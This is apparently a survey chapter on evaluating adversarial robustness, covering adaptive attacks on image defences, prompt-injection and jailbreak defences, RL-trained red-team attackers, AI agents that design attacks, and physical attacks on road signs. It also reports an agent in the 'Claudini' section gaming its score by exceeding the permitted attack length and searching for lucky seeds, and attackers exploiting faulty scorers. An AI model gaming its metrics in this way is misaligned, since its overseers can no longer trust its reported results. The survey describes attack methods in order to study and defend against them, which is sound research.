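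Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each input before averaging. If c(a, x) is 1 when the classifier is still correct after attack a on input x, and 0 otherwise, the figure to report is

average over x of [ min over a of c(a, x) ],

and not the minimum over a of the average. Under this rule, adding another attack can lower the reported accuracy but never raise it, so testers lose nothing by including methods that seem weaker. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes adding a gradient-free attack to the collection as the standard remedy for hidden gradients. The same paper compares attacks that may change only 50 pixels of an image. A random search did worse than a gradient-based one on three of five models, but not on the other two.

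Tests of randomised defences need an additional rule for counting successful attacks, because the same image may get different labels on different tries. Tramèr and colleagues found that one defence misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the defence got it wrong. To exclude such chance errors, Athalye and colleagues also reported results that counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten tries.

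### Why adaptive tests still failed

By 2020 nearly all developers tested their defences with attacks they called adaptive, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from leading conferences and found ways around all of them, using only known techniques. They reported every defence they selected, but they chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result cannot be used to estimate how often published defences fail.

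Some developers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it. Others had given their attack the wrong goal. One defence used a classifier to label the image, then a separate detector for that label to confirm it. Its developers' attack tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong labels at once, although an attacker needs to fool only one. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one label at a time, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. They had expected this defence to hold because its developers seemed to have done everything right.

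Published results sometimes contain clues to such mistakes. In one paper, an attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one common loss function and 32% with another, when the difference is normally a few percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that it left out the sign operation in step 3 of projected gradient descent. Other warning signs were attacks of only 20 to 40 steps, no repeated starts, no graph of accuracy against ε, and accuracy that stayed above zero even after very large changes to the input. One defence with several of these signs had a reported accuracy of 50%, which a better attack reduced to 0.16%.

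No single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences. AutoAttack had been run on four of them, and in two cases it succeeded only partially where a tailored attack succeeded completely. Tramèr and colleagues offer an informal rule that, for any given attack, somebody can build a non-robust defence that stops it. Resistance to a known attack is therefore only a basic check. They also argue that people will always have to design adaptive attacks by hand, but AI systems that can design attacks have since put this view in question.

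When an adaptive attack stops making progress, testers have to decide whether the measured accuracy is the model's true accuracy under attack or whether a better attack would lower it further. Tramèr and colleagues thought they were close to the true figure for the defence with separate detectors, because the defence was simple and because doubling the number of steps and restarting ten times reduced accuracy by only one more percentage point. Their judgement is reasonable, but this evidence doesn't prove that a better attack would fail to lower accuracy much further.

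### The same mistake with language models

Gradient search is much less effective on text than on images because an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount, as they can a pixel's brightness. Changing even one word may have unpredictable effects. Without a reliable attack that took little compute, many developers of defences for language models went back to testing against fixed lists of old attacks.

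*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), presented at USENIX Security in 2026, tested twelve such defences. Some were meant to stop users from obtaining prohibited content, and others to stop hostile text in a document or email from redirecting the model. The researchers used four kinds of search: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search guided by a language model, and manual search by people. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported success rates near zero. For one defence, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a fixed set of attacks to 96% under an adaptive attack.

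The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an AI judge do not explain the result. But they tested different defences on different tasks, so the rates cannot be used to rank the defences. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much harder each defence had made the attack. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, report a similar pattern at Google DeepMind, where many defences that did well on a fixed test set failed after small changes to the attacks.

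An adaptive attacker also learns from failed attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) set language models against each other in 21 simulated tasks, such as keeping an invented password secret. The attacking model could see the defender's earlier answers, while the defender started afresh each time. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the defending model. Within 15 rounds, the success rate had reached 7.9% to 16.8%, and it was still rising when the test ended.

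Extra tries alone could explain much of that increase, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three of the tasks. Attackers that could see their previous attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that also had 15 attempts but no memory succeeded in none. The sample is small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Scoring only first attempts would have made these models look almost perfectly secure.

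### How much should the attacker know?

Developers may reasonably object that these tests are too harsh, since few real attackers know everything about their target. Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system should not rely on a secret that is hard to replace, partly answers this objection. Carlini and colleagues add that attackers must not be able to work out the secret by using the system. New random numbers drawn for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random number added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by comparing the actual output with the expected one.

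Keeping a defence's design secret may also protect it less than developers hope. Against one defence, Nasr and colleagues' attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the design and 95% of the time with it. The worst case can also matter even when nobody is trying to cause it, as when someone wants to know how badly a self-driving car's vision system could fail.

Knowing how a defence works is different from having access to its weights. An attacker on a commercial service can read published papers about its defences but usually cannot download the model. A test of a particular spam filter can reasonably assume the same limits, and Carlini and colleagues accept that it will look very different from a worst-case test. Shi and colleagues' simulated attackers saw only Gemini's outputs or, at most, its output probabilities, and could not see the private data they were trying to steal,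 but they could still adapt to each defence. Wang and colleagues' Go adversaries also had only grey-box access. Athalye and colleagues would give an attacker at least knowledge of the model's architecture and training method, and the ability to query it.

It is reasonable to assume a weaker attacker when the operator can enforce the limits on that attacker. There is little point in assuming that an attacker who can run their own copy of the model will stop after a hundred steps. Athalye and colleagues note that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. But if every attempt has to go through a service that can close accounts, the number of attempts is limited in practice. The operator may also be able to link attempts. In another of Jain and colleagues' experiments, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defending model could remember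 earlier rounds.

A test that limited the attacker to a few hundred queries would be too weak for a reward model used to train a policy. But white-box access might be more than the policy's learning algorithm will ever have, since it usually receives scores without the reward model's gradients.

### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

After more than a decade of work, image classifiers are still far from robust to small changes. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected results for 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard, which measures accuracy under AutoAttack. The most robust model in each category had these scores:

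| Images and limit on each pixel | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

ImageNet consists of larger photographs in a thousand categories, and its limit is half as large. There has been substantial progress since 2018, when Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for the better of the two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, at almost the same limit as in the table. But the best model still gets a quarter of these simple images wrong under attack, and as of July 2026 the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The scores are upper bounds, since a stronger attack could lower them, and only a mathematical guarantee can rule that out.

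Robust models tend to have lower ordinary accuracy, but the last column of the table overstates the loss because the best ordinary models often have better architectures. When Bunzel compared models with the same or similar architectures, the average loss from adversarial training ranged from 3.5 percentage points, for a weaker type of attack on CIFAR-10, to 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The loss may be smaller for language models. Shi and colleagues report that adversarial training made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably reducing its performance on other tasks, though they do not consider it a sufficient defence on its own.

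## Automated red-teaming

Red-teaming means looking for a system's failures by playing the part of its attacker. In automated red-teaming, a program or an AI model does the looking. Almost every method repeats the same four steps:

1. Propose an input.
2. Run the target model on it.
3. Score the result, for example by having a second model judge whether the target's reply is harmful.
4. Use the score to improve the next proposal.

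Projected gradient descent is one such loop. It alters an image, scores the result by the classifier's loss and uses the gradient to choose the next alteration. Generating altered inputs is much harder with text.

### Why text is hard to search

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) puts typical vocabularies at 30,000 to 150,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token strings, far too many to try.

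Tokens are discrete, so gradients are much less useful for finding adversarial text than for finding adversarial images. This is a greater obstacle than the number of possible texts, since a photograph has even more possible versions. Replacing a single token can also change the correct label, as it does in many synonym attacks.

### Three kinds of proposer

Some programs use gradients to guide a search over tokens, which requires white-box access. At each step, the program uses the gradient to estimate roughly which replacement tokens would help most, runs the model on a sample of them, and keeps the best. Each step takes a lot of compute (Ehghaghi and colleagues tested 128 candidates per step), and the result is often a meaningless string that no ordinary user would type.

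A language model can also act as the proposer. It reads its last attempt, the target's reply and the judge's verdict, then writes a new one. It does not need the target's weights, it writes fluent text, and it can switch to a completely different approach in one step. Different attacking models also find different failures. Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attackers and got 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker found, though the three together also had three times as many contests.

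The drawback is that the attacking model starts from scratch on each new task. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *PIPETTE* that such a search can take hundreds of runs per task, which makes it a strong test but an impractical way to produce thousands of training examples. The alternative is to train the attacker by reinforcement learning. Training changes its weights, so what works on one task carries over to others, and the trained attacker can write a new attack in a single pass.

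### The first trained attackers

Perez, Huang and colleagues introduced this approach at DeepMind in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They looked for questions that led a 280-billion-parameter chatbot to give offensive replies. A smaller model, trained on conversations that people had labelled, scored the replies.

"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" (Perez et al., 2022) first used a language model with no additional training, prompting it to list questions to ask someone. Of half a million questions, 3.7% (18,444) drew a reply that a classifier rated as offensive. The question-writing model was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the more offensive the classifier rated the reply. The success rate rose above 40%, but the questions became much less varied, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible,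 what would you do?"

That run used the weakest penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the strongest penalty Perez and colleagues tested, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human testers. The two sets of questions still exposed partly different failures, since 36% of the human testers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from the trained attackers.

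### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

Suppose one approach succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. An attacker that always uses the first earns an average reward of 0.6, while one that alternates between the two earns 0.55. Training for the highest average reward therefore eliminates the second approach, even if that approach exposes a separate weakness. When two approaches are equally good, the attacker may still settle on whichever it finds first, because each success makes it more likely to use that approach again.

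A stronger penalty for drifting preserves variety, but it ties the attacker to a starting model that may be bad at attacking. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, instead paid the attacker for novelty. For a prompt x that draws a reply y, their reward is in essence

R(y) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x),

minus the usual penalty for drifting and with a further bonus for randomness. B₁ is lower the more word sequences x shares with earlier prompts. B₂ is lower the closer x is to them in meaning, which a separate model measures by converting each prompt into a list of numbers. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each bonus. In the example above, once the attacker has overused the first approach and its bonus has dropped to zero, a bonus of 0.2 makes the second approach worth 0.7 against 0.6.

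At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, compared several attackers against GPT-4 Turbo. Their own method first generates thousands of different goals, so that variety does not depend on the attacker. The attacker then makes a series of attempts at each goal and earns more for attempts that differ from its earlier ones. In the table, higher variety means that the attacks are less alike:

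| Attacker | Success rate | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted with an example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained with Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Trained on varied goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, with a reward for differing from earlier attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with a reward for differing in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

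Each trained attacker's figures are averages over three training runs. Results varied widely between runs, particularly with Hong and colleagues' rewards. Still, using varied goals and rewarding attacks for being different recovered much of the lost variety and only modestly reduced success.

These numbers may not measure the right kind of variety. Human readers found the attacks in the third row fairly uniform despite their score. Beutel and colleagues also had to penalise long attacks because an attacker could make its attempts look different by adding arbitrary text.

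### Many successes, few weaknesses

He and colleagues tested whether this matters for defence against prompt injection, in which hostile text in a document or web page redirects an AI agent that reads it. They used two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack the same small model on 560 tasks. Both tools were trained by reinforcement learning with some incentive for variety. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

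He and colleagues then trained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three new attacks. The most successful attack on the copy trained on the larger collection worked 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. They argue that the tools mostly reworded a few strategies, so the extra attacks taught the model little. In their analysis, the share of unseen attacks that each collection's strategies could explain soon levelled off.

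The evidence is suggestive but thin. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, points out that the two rates represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and that the researchers picked those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. The larger collection also gave the worse result in two of the other three comparisons, but all three differences were only one or two tasks.

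The attacker in He et al. earns a bonus only when a successful attack uses a strategy not yet in its collection. After three models were trained on the attacks it found, persistent attackers succeeded against them on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. He et al. also changed how the defending model trains, so the variety of attacks does not fully explain the low rate. According to *AutoPI* (2026), most prompt-injection attackers still optimise for success and query efficiency, but not explicitly for diversity.

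### How robustness changes with compute

Searches improve with more computing power, but so does adversarial training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the research organisation FAR.AI, measured both effects. It mainly used language models turned into classifiers, ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. The tasks included recognising spam and telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

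Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, a gradient-guided attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. But on spam, one model was easier to attack than another that was less than a fiftieth of its size. Increasing the attack's compute, by contrast, smoothly raised its success rate against models of every size.

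On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training, each adding only 200 new adversarial inputs, reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against a model that has had a given amount of adversarial training. If D is the compute spent on training and A the compute needed for the attack, the results roughly follow

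A ∝ D^s, with s below 1 for every size of model.

If s were 0.5, for instance, quadrupling the training compute would only double the compute an attacker needs. So at any given model size, the attacker gains when both sides increase their compute by the same factor. But larger models took more compute to attack for the same amount of training compute, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues.

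That is an extrapolation from fairly small models and one main attack. The exponent also does not show whether the developer or the attacker uses more compute in total. A developer trains the model once, while an attacker who searches separately for each input, as in this study, uses more compute with every input.

The gains from adversarial training depended on how closely a new attack resembled the one used in training. Training against the gradient-guided attack also protected models of all sizes against a weaker kind of search. When the researchers moved the adversarial text from the end of the message to slightly earlier, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

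### Reporting risk against the attacker's compute

An attack success rate after ten attempts treats all attempts as equally expensive, although a gradient-guided step can require over a hundred times as much computation as a single query. In June 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues proposed plotting risk against compute instead. They count basic arithmetic operations, of which a model with N parameters uses about 2NL to process L tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model that generates 300 tokens therefore uses about 4.2 trillion. Their measures are:

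- Risk, R(λ), is the share of trials in which the attack succeeds within λ attempts.
- Average compute, C(λ), is the average number of operations per trial, up to the first success or the λth attempt. It includes the target, the judge and any attacking model.
- Compute to 50% risk is the smallest C(λ) at which R(λ) reaches 0.5. If the risk never gets that high within the permitted attempts, the value is infinite.
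- Average efficiency is the area under the curve of R against C, divided by the largest value of C. This formula gives an average risk between 0 and 1, but the paper reports risk per trillion operations, so its figures appear to include a further division by compute.

They allowed ten attempts and tried three attacks on models of different sizes from the same family. The table gives the compute to 50% risk in trillions of operations, followed by the success rate after ten attempts:

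| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided token search | 20.0 (99%) | 173.7 (81%) | 399.7 (73%) |
| Rewriting by a language model | 15.5 (99%) | 33.9 (97%) | 38.9 (97%) |
| Fixed templates | 8.2 (99%) | 13.4 (98%) | 22.8 (94%) |

From the smallest model to the largest, the computation required rose 20-fold for the gradient-guided attack but only 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects far more against attacks that need a lot of computation than against those that need little. The success rates support this, but the computation figures exaggerate the difference. A model with about 15 times as many parameters takes about 15 times as much computation to run, so most of the 20-fold rise would occur even if the larger model were no harder to fool. The total for a template attack also includes running the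 judge, which was the same size in every test, so the total rises less as the target gets larger.

A model's resistance to one attack can be a poor guide to its resistance to another. Rewriting succeeded 75% of the time against a 4-billion-parameter model with extra safety training, compared with 98% against the original version. But the gradient-guided attack succeeded more often against the safety-trained model, at 67% compared with 36%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training had used only attacks in natural language. They also found that the effort an attack required varied about fivefold between categories of harmful request on the same model.

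The limit of ten attempts is low. An attack that succeeds in 49% of trials by the tenth attempt gets an infinite score on this measure, even if an eleventh attempt would take it past 50%. None of the three attacks was adapted to a particular defence either, so the true values could be lower.

### AI agents that design attacks

The methods so far automate the search but leave its design to people. AI agents can now do some of that design. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers, of which 51 are research code from published papers and 24 are simplified versions from a self-study course. For each implementation, an agent receives the code and 1,000 images and must return altered images, changing each pixel by no more than a set limit. The attack succeeds if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than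 half its original value. A program can check this, so the benchmark needs no judge.

In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent on the research code broke 11 of the 51 defences, or 21%. The agents worked in four stages, and this one ran 31 of the defences correctly, obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. When a defence hid its gradients, it never found the right remedy. Another agent broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the research code. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated software library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that the old version did not have.

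In the benchmark's July 2025 conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the research defences. A combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the scores are a minimum for what current agents can do.

In a later study, *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave agents the more general task of inventing attack algorithms that work on many language models. They report that the agents' algorithms beat more than 30 existing ones, with a success rate of up to 80% against one openly available safety classifier, compared with 48% for the best existing algorithm. The abstract of the conference version gives 40% for the agents' algorithms and at most 10% for existing ones, so it is more certain that the agents' algorithms did better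 than by how much.

The agents mostly recombined published ideas and tuned their settings, and they did much worse without a library of earlier attacks. The researchers still argue that any new defence should at least have to survive this kind of automated attack. Adaptive testing has depended on scarce experts, so automating it would make it much easier to require.

### False finds

An automated search for failures finds whatever its scorer rewards, even when the scorer is wrong. Suppose one kind of prompt causes a real failure 30% of the time, while another draws harmless replies that the scorer wrongly flags 80% of the time. An attacker trained on the scorer's verdicts will produce more of the second kind. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker can get reward by finding weaknesses in either the target or the scorer, and they call this an open problem.

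The scorer may also reward something other than what the testers wanted. In Beutel and colleagues' experiment, half the reward for success came from a general moderation classifier and half from a check on whether the attack had achieved its assigned goal. The attackers got little of their reward from the second half. Those trained to make a series of different attempts succeeded about 80% of the time according to the moderation classifier, but achieved their assigned goals only 3% of the time.

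Agents that design attacks can also game the metric used to score them. In one run described in *Claudini*, an agent ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions. It then exceeded the permitted length of the attack text and searched for lucky random starting points. Its score improved dramatically on the example it was working on, but not on unseen examples.

Testers have to confirm an apparent failure outside the loop that found it. They can run the input on the original target again, several times if its replies vary, and have somebody else score the result. When a classifier is unreliable, Perez and colleagues recommend treating the failures it flags only as candidates for other classifiers or people to check. If the attack altered an existing input, testers also need to make sure that the reference judgement still applies. Howe and colleagues designed two of their tasks so that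 the attack could not change the correct label, and checked a random sample by hand in the others. They also excluded ordinary errors by counting only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

These checks do not recover failures that the scorer missed. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the scorer's threshold to catch more of them, which also gives people more false alarms to sort through. Testers can also label a sample of the replies that the scorer passed, as they must to detect a circular evaluation.

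Confirmed finds may still duplicate one another, so testers need to group them before counting. Perez and colleagues sorted theirs into 100 clusters by the words they contained. Because two attacks can share almost no words and still rely on the same strategy, He and colleagues consider wording a poor guide. They had a language model describe how each attack worked and compared the descriptions.

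## Attacks that people can carry out

A human-executable attack is one that a person can perform without any computation at the time, regardless of how it was discovered. Spammers, for example, can learn by trial and error which wordings get delivered. People can also perform some attacks that a program discovered, and have beaten superhuman Go programs by hand with a strategy that a trained adversary found. Projected gradient descent is not human-executable, because it needs a computer to calculate new pixel changes for each image.

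Printed patterns are a borderline case because a computer calculates the pattern in advance, but anyone can then stick it to a wall. Repeating the attack requires the image file, since a description of the pattern is not enough. Other patterns are simple enough to describe in a few words. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black-and-white stripes can make an autonomous vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle.

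Limits on computing power or the number of queries do little to stop a known attack, because it may need only one try. If the attack is easy to describe, thousands of people can use it once one person has discovered it. Such an attack is also unusually informative for developers, because it often points to something the classifier has failed to learn. A change to thousands of pixels proves that a classifier can fail but gives developers little insight into why.

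### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In 2022, as part of a Redwood Research project, Ziegler and colleagues measured how long people take to fool an injury classifier before and after adversarial training. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. The classifier was built to filter a story generator, which read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. It had 304 million parameters and estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury.

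The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, about 10% of them injurious. They then attacked it in three rounds and trained a new version after each one:

1. Contractors wrote passages by hand on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a passage if the score was below 5% and they believed that it contained an injury. This round added 1,492 training examples.
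2. GPT-3, a large language model of the time, paraphrased the handwritten passages. The researchers discarded every paraphrase that the classifier caught and continued until they had five to ten others for each original. This added 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote injurious passages with the help of an editing tool, which added 4,904 examples.

Many of these examples were not real failures. Labellers found an injury in 46% of the handwritten examples, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites. The screening in the second round probably lowered the figure for paraphrases, because it kept paraphrases that the classifier accepted, including those it rightly accepted because they no longer contained an injury.

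The tool combined a gradient-guided search with human judgement. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the tool highlighted the tokens for which small changes to these numbers would affect the score most. When a contractor clicked on a token, the tool listed replacements that another language model had proposed as plausible ways to fill the gap, sorted by how much each would lower the score. Contractors could also insert suggested tokens, or ignore the suggestions and type their own text.

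One recorded attack took 23 minutes. The original passage described a search for survivors among "over a hundred bodies", and the classifier gave it a 67% chance of containing an injury. Suggested replacements reduced the score to 6.6%. The attacker then added a clause by hand, which raised it to 11%. Further suggestions brought it down to 0.6%. Another manual edit raised it to 7.2%, and a last series of changes reduced it to 0.2%. One of the last versions still mentioned "mummified rotting bodies", but its English was very strange.

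Ziegler and colleagues timed contractors with and without the tool. The table gives the average time to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier. But a contractor with the tool could fool the final classifier in 26 minutes, only slightly longer than an unaided contractor had needed for the original one.

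The final classifier also caught most of the rewrites that contractors had aimed at earlier versions. Rewrites aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that most of its remaining weaknesses were already present in those versions.

### Two misses in 2,447

The classifier did very well on ordinary passages. The researchers set the rejection threshold as low as they could without noticeably reducing the quality of the stories. To measure quality, they asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered sentences. They required 95% confidence that people would prefer the filtered ones at least 48% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. With the resulting thresholds, the system rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury, including about a quarter of harmless sentences.

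The researchers then tested the classifier on 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury. It missed two of these, and both were debatable. In one, a character tells another that he "didn't look so good last time", which could mean he had been either hurt or drunk.

The original classifier, with no adversarial training, also missed two. The low miss rate therefore came from the strict threshold, and this test would have shown no benefit from adversarial training. Two or three misses are too few to compare the classifiers, but the timed attacks showed a difference.

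Deliberate search finds failures much faster than random sampling. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that about 0.003% of the sentences that passed the original classifier contained an injury, so someone checking them at random would have to read about 33,000 to find one failure. Contractors with the tool needed 13 minutes to find one. However, the contractors could write any passage, including ones that the story generator would almost never produce. The failures they found show that the classifier was easy to fool, but not that the filtered generator often described injuries.

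### The reassessment

Later in 2022, Redwood Research said in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that its original announcement had been too positive. The project had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and it had fallen well short. Adversarial training had not measurably reduced failures on random passages or eliminated flagrant failures. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a researcher produced a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he "died instantly". The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

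The classifier learned poorly from its adversarial training examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it accepted more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites, although labellers had found injuries in most of them. Redwood attributes this partly to the classifier's small size and to having only about 6,000 injurious adversarial examples.

Redwood also blames the instructions it gave to contractors. It had asked them to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, so they wrote borderline cases. As a result, the classifier saw few flagrant ones in training. Many contractors also found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. The trick worked for a long time because the researchers retrained the classifier only once during the third round. More frequent retraining might have forced contractors to look for other weaknesses.

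Redwood suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the odd style of the attacks. If so, the doubled times are weak evidence of robustness to injuries described in normal prose. Redwood does not conclude that adversarial training cannot work, since its own mistakes could explain the disappointing results. But the project is good evidence that a few thousand human-written attacks do not make a small classifier robust, even on a task this narrow.

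### Copy/paste attacks on image classifiers

In a copy/paste attack, someone pastes a photograph of one natural object into another photograph, and the classifier gives an unrelated answer. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used a program to find candidates for such attacks and people to interpret them:

1. Choose a source category, such as bees, and a wrong answer, such as "fly".
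2. Use an image generator to produce a small patch that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. Optimise the patch over many different photographs of bees, so that it cannot rely on the details of any one of them.
3. Look at several such patches for a recurring feature that resembles a natural object.
4. Paste a photograph of that object into photographs of bees and see whether the classifier makes the same mistake.

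The patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. The classifier labelled one photograph a bee with 55% confidence, but with a traffic light pasted in, it labelled the photograph a fly with 97% confidence.

The last step is needed because people can misread a patch. The coloured circles might have been irrelevant, and the patch might have worked through some fine texture that nobody noticed. An ordinary photograph of a traffic light would not contain that texture, so the photograph's success supports the researchers' explanation. The result is also a clear error, because "bee" and "traffic light" are defensible labels for the combined picture and "fly" is not.

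The evidence in this first study was limited. For most of the attacks, the researchers tried up to ten natural objects and displayed the six photographs out of 50 on which pasting had the greatest effect. They did not claim success in making the classifier label pictures of traffic lights as flies. They also printed ten of their best generated patches and photographed them beside nine everyday objects, such as a banana and a toaster. The classifier's average confidence in the intended wrong answer was 31% but varied widely, and the patches lost less than half their effect when printed. This test used generated patches, so it does not show how well an arrangement of real objects would work.

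*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automates the search. Its program generates ten patches, then searches 265,457 natural images for those that produce activity inside the classifier most similar to that produced by the patches. It excludes images that the classifier already associates with the wrong answer, tries the 300 closest on photographs from the source category, and keeps the best ten.

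The program found working versions of all nine copy/paste attacks that the researchers knew of for ImageNet classifiers. They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of categories that the classifier tended to confuse, and on 100 pairs in which it had to mistake clothing for something found in traffic, such as a fire engine. They counted a patch as at least 50% successful if it produced the intended wrong answer that often, after subtracting the classifier's ordinary rate of giving that answer:

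| Natural images pasted in | Share at least 50% successful |
|---|---|
| Similar categories, all 50,000 selected images | 6.9% |
| Similar categories, best image for each of 5,000 pairs | 19% |
| Similar categories, control using pieces of photographs of the wrong answer | 10.4% |
| Clothing and traffic, all 1,000 selected images | 0.1% |

In the control, the researchers pasted in the central part of a photograph from the target category. To make the classifier mistake an envelope for a carton, for example, they would paste in part of a real carton. This worked more often than pasting in the images the program selected, but it reveals only what a person would already expect about the classifier. The program's selections included a cat, which could make the classifier label an envelope "carton", and a young child, which could make it label a tandem bicycle "tricycle". The researchers attribute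 these errors to biases in the training photographs, in which cats presumably often sit in boxes and children ride tricycles.

The clothing experiment shows the method's main limitation. Generated patches usually fooled the classifier on more than half the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural images did. Either the program is bad at finding natural objects that link unrelated categories, or few such objects exist. Still, 54% of the selected images fooled the classifier on at least one photograph.

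### Road signs and real cars

Researchers have been trying to fool cars with altered road signs for years. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Most later work tested research models, often on still photographs. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), for example, tested four models on photographs of one altered speed-limit sign, taken from four distances of up to 4.58 metres. The ordinary models were right in 6 of the 16 cases, and versions trained with a new defence were right in 12.

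Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on cars that people can buy. They reproduced three published attacks that were meant to hide a sign from the camera and had already transferred between research models. They calculated each attack on two openly available research models and applied the printed results to stop signs and 25 mph signs. They tested four popular cars from 2023 or 2024. One car could recognise both signs and the others only one, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and research model.

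The researchers drove on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They started about 50 metres from each sign, approached at 5 mph and noted whether the car displayed the sign when the driver needed it. They made three runs for each combination. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs on every run.

Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign on all three runs, and the other 28 never hid it. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested transfer between models. Both successes involved the stop sign on the same car, and came from the two attacks with the lower transfer rates in the original papers. The third attack had succeeded 89.8% of the time in its own paper but failed on all four cars. The laboratory results therefore overestimated the danger to most of the cars but underestimated it for one.

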